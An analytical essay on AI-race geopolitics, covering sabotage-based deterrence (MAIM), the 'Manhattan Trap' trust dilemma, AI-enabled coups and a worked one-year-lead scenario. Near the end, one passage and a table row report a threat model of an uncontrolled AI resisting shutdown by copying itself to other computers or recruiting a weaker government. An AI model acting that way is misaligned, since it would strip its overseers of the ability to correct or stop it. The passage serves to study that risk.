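Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that rivals would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before it pulled away. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made this incentive central to *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to respond to any bid for dominance through AI with preventive sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Sabotage might begin with secret interference, continue with open cyberattacks and end, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. If every government expects this response, the threat should deter them all from making such a bid.

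Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But neither country has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already fighting a war.

Critics doubt that sabotage would produce stable deterrence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line (a nuclear attack) and that AI development has no equivalent. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work.

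False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a government assesses its rival once a month and has a 5 percent chance each time of wrongly concluding that a breakthrough is imminent. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84 percent.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also questions whether sabotage would stop a project or merely delay it. A two-month delay would leave most of a one-year lead intact. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect projects to become harder to sabotage quietly as their security improves. Rivals might then be able to threaten only missile strikes, which would be far more dangerous.

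Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the task is to make those threats safer and more predictable. A rival probably would at least try sabotage, but it is much less certain that fear of sabotage would keep everyone from building superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying instead on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

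Open war looks less likely than sabotage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they think many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. A government that overestimated superintelligence might start a war to stop something that would never have threatened it. Mueller also suggests that China might be content to follow the leader closely and copy it, and so have no reason to attack.

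### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if both assumptions are true, a race is dangerous in three ways.

A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. Stealing the technology would be safer for the rival but would end the leader's lead. So the better the leader protects its secrets, the more reason the rival has to attack.

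The leader might also lose control of its AI. To defeat every army and every competing AI, a system would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to make it safe. If its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to. In their example, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above about 11 percent, so inspections wouldn't have to be very reliable.

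That low figure depends on how little a country gains from winning alone. The next table changes only this value.

| Value of winning alone | Confidence needed that the other side will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | Holding back is never better |

In the last row, the race has become, or is close to becoming, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A study reported by RAND finds that the race to general AI could take this form. A government would value winning alone highly if it were confident of controlling its AI and avoiding war, but little if it shared Katzke and Futerman's fears. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race can create conditions for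 cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence if they race. They see a 20 percent chance that, if they hold back, China builds one and either dominates them or loses control of it. Racing then looks safer if they ignore the risk of war. But if racing also carried a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, its total risk would be 23.5 percent and holding back would be safer.

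*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* raises the different objection that waiting in an AI race protects nobody if someone else builds the dangerous system, whereas a country in a nuclear standoff can wait safely as long as it can retaliate. The objection holds if the rival will build the system regardless, but waiting does reduce the risk if it makes the rival slow down too.

The weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap* is its optimism about inspection. It treats a superintelligence project as easy to distinguish from civilian AI, citing research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on technologies with both military and civilian uses. But in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI itself in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. Developments in 2026 support their view, as leading companies use much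 the same models to serve customers and to do AI research. An inspector who finds a huge data centre therefore still has to learn what is running inside it.

Mateusz adds that the race could give everyone powerful weapons without giving anyone a decisive advantage, leaving the United States and China in a costlier and more dangerous version of the Cold War. Both sides of this debate tend to neglect that outcome.

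### The leader's own reluctance

A president might refuse to act even with a large advantage. Lalwani imagines an AI that claims to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon is. The president would have to believe this untested claim, then order an attack with hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war would look like, but have only a vague idea of what losing an AI race would mean.

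American leaders held back during their nuclear monopoly, but future leaders with a similar advantage might not. A leader who expected to lose the advantage within months, or feared an attack, might risk using it. Leaders would also be less reluctant to take over a rival's computers without bloodshed than to start a nuclear war.

### Who would hold the advantage

These obstacles apply mainly when one state tries to control another. They change if a company, a small group or an AI system holds the advantage.

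| Holder | Forces at the start | What nuclear deterrence does | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Army, police and often nuclear weapons | Limits what it can take from nuclear rivals | Rival states and its own reluctance |
| A company | Almost none | Matters little at first, because the company has to deal with its own government | Its government |
| A small group inside a state | Whatever forces obey it | Protects it from foreign intervention | Officials and soldiers who refuse orders |
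| An AI its makers don't control | None, unless it gains access to weapons or persuades people to help | Works poorly, because the AI has no cities to lose | People who notice early enough to shut it down |

A company would need either its government's help or enough secrecy that the government didn't act until it was too late. Secrecy is hard for a company that depends on large data centres and the public electricity grid.

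A small group could seize power in its own country with a much smaller lead than a state would need to control its rivals. For example, a US lead too small to control China might still let such a group end democracy in the United States. The group wouldn't have to defeat a foreign deterrent, and its own country couldn't use nuclear weapons against plotters in the capital without destroying itself. Coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems that obey one person could replace them. Fearon, who is sceptical about foreign conquest, cites research on the danger of such coups and thinks nobody could safely trust even their own government with godlike AI.

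The threat of nuclear retaliation would do little to deter an AI that didn't care about any population, though the AI might still fear losing the power stations and data centres it ran on. Rendall and colleagues expect such an AI to resist being switched off, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or offering its help to a weaker government. They also warn that people might attack because they feared the AI was about to take over, and that the AI might act first because it expected them to attack.

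### A country one year ahead

Suppose country A automates its AI research a year before country B. A's military technology then advances ten times as fast as usual. B has 100 nuclear warheads that would survive an ordinary attack, and A wants to force B to stop developing AI. The table gives one plausible outcome at each step and the assumption behind it.

| Step | Outcome for A | Assumption | If the assumption is wrong |
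|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | 10 years of ordinary progress | Research is 10 times as fast | At 30 times, the lead is worth 30 years |
| Sabotage and theft | B steals A's model after six months and needs two more to run it, so the lead is 8 months | A's security fails | With good security, A keeps 12 months |
| Building forces | Three months go on design, and factories grow by a third in the other five | Factories take a year to double | If they double monthly, they grow 32-fold |
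| Nuclear deterrent | A 37 percent chance that no warhead gets through | Each warhead has a 1 percent chance of getting through | At 0.05 percent, the chance is 95 percent |
| Coalition | 13 percent, if an ally of B adds another 100 warheads | The ally joins | If A buys off the ally, it stays at 37 percent |
| A's reluctance | A doesn't attack | Its leader won't accept a high risk of losing a city | A desperate leader might attack |
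| Lasting control | B rebuilds its AI projects in secret | A can't inspect or occupy B | With reliable inspections, A could stop B |

The 1 percent in the fourth row comes from assuming that A destroys 95 percent of the warheads before launch and intercepts 80 percent of the rest, and that each warhead's fate is independent of the others. In a real attack, one mistake by A about where B hides its submarines could spare dozens of warheads at once, so even the 95 percent chance in the last column would be unreliable.

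Under these assumptions, A gets better intelligence, better weapons and a stronger negotiating position, perhaps strong enough to win some limits on B's AI, but it doesn't get control over B. To get more, A would need something that improved its chances at several steps at once, such as an AI far more capable than the scenario assumes.

That possibility makes it misleading to multiply separate chances. If A had a one-in-three chance of overcoming each of the six obstacles after the first row, its overall chance would be about 0.14 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that A's AI is capable enough to raise each of those chances to 95 percent, the overall chance rises to about 7.5 percent, more than 50 times as high. Nearly all of that 7.5 percent comes from the case in which the AI is that capable.
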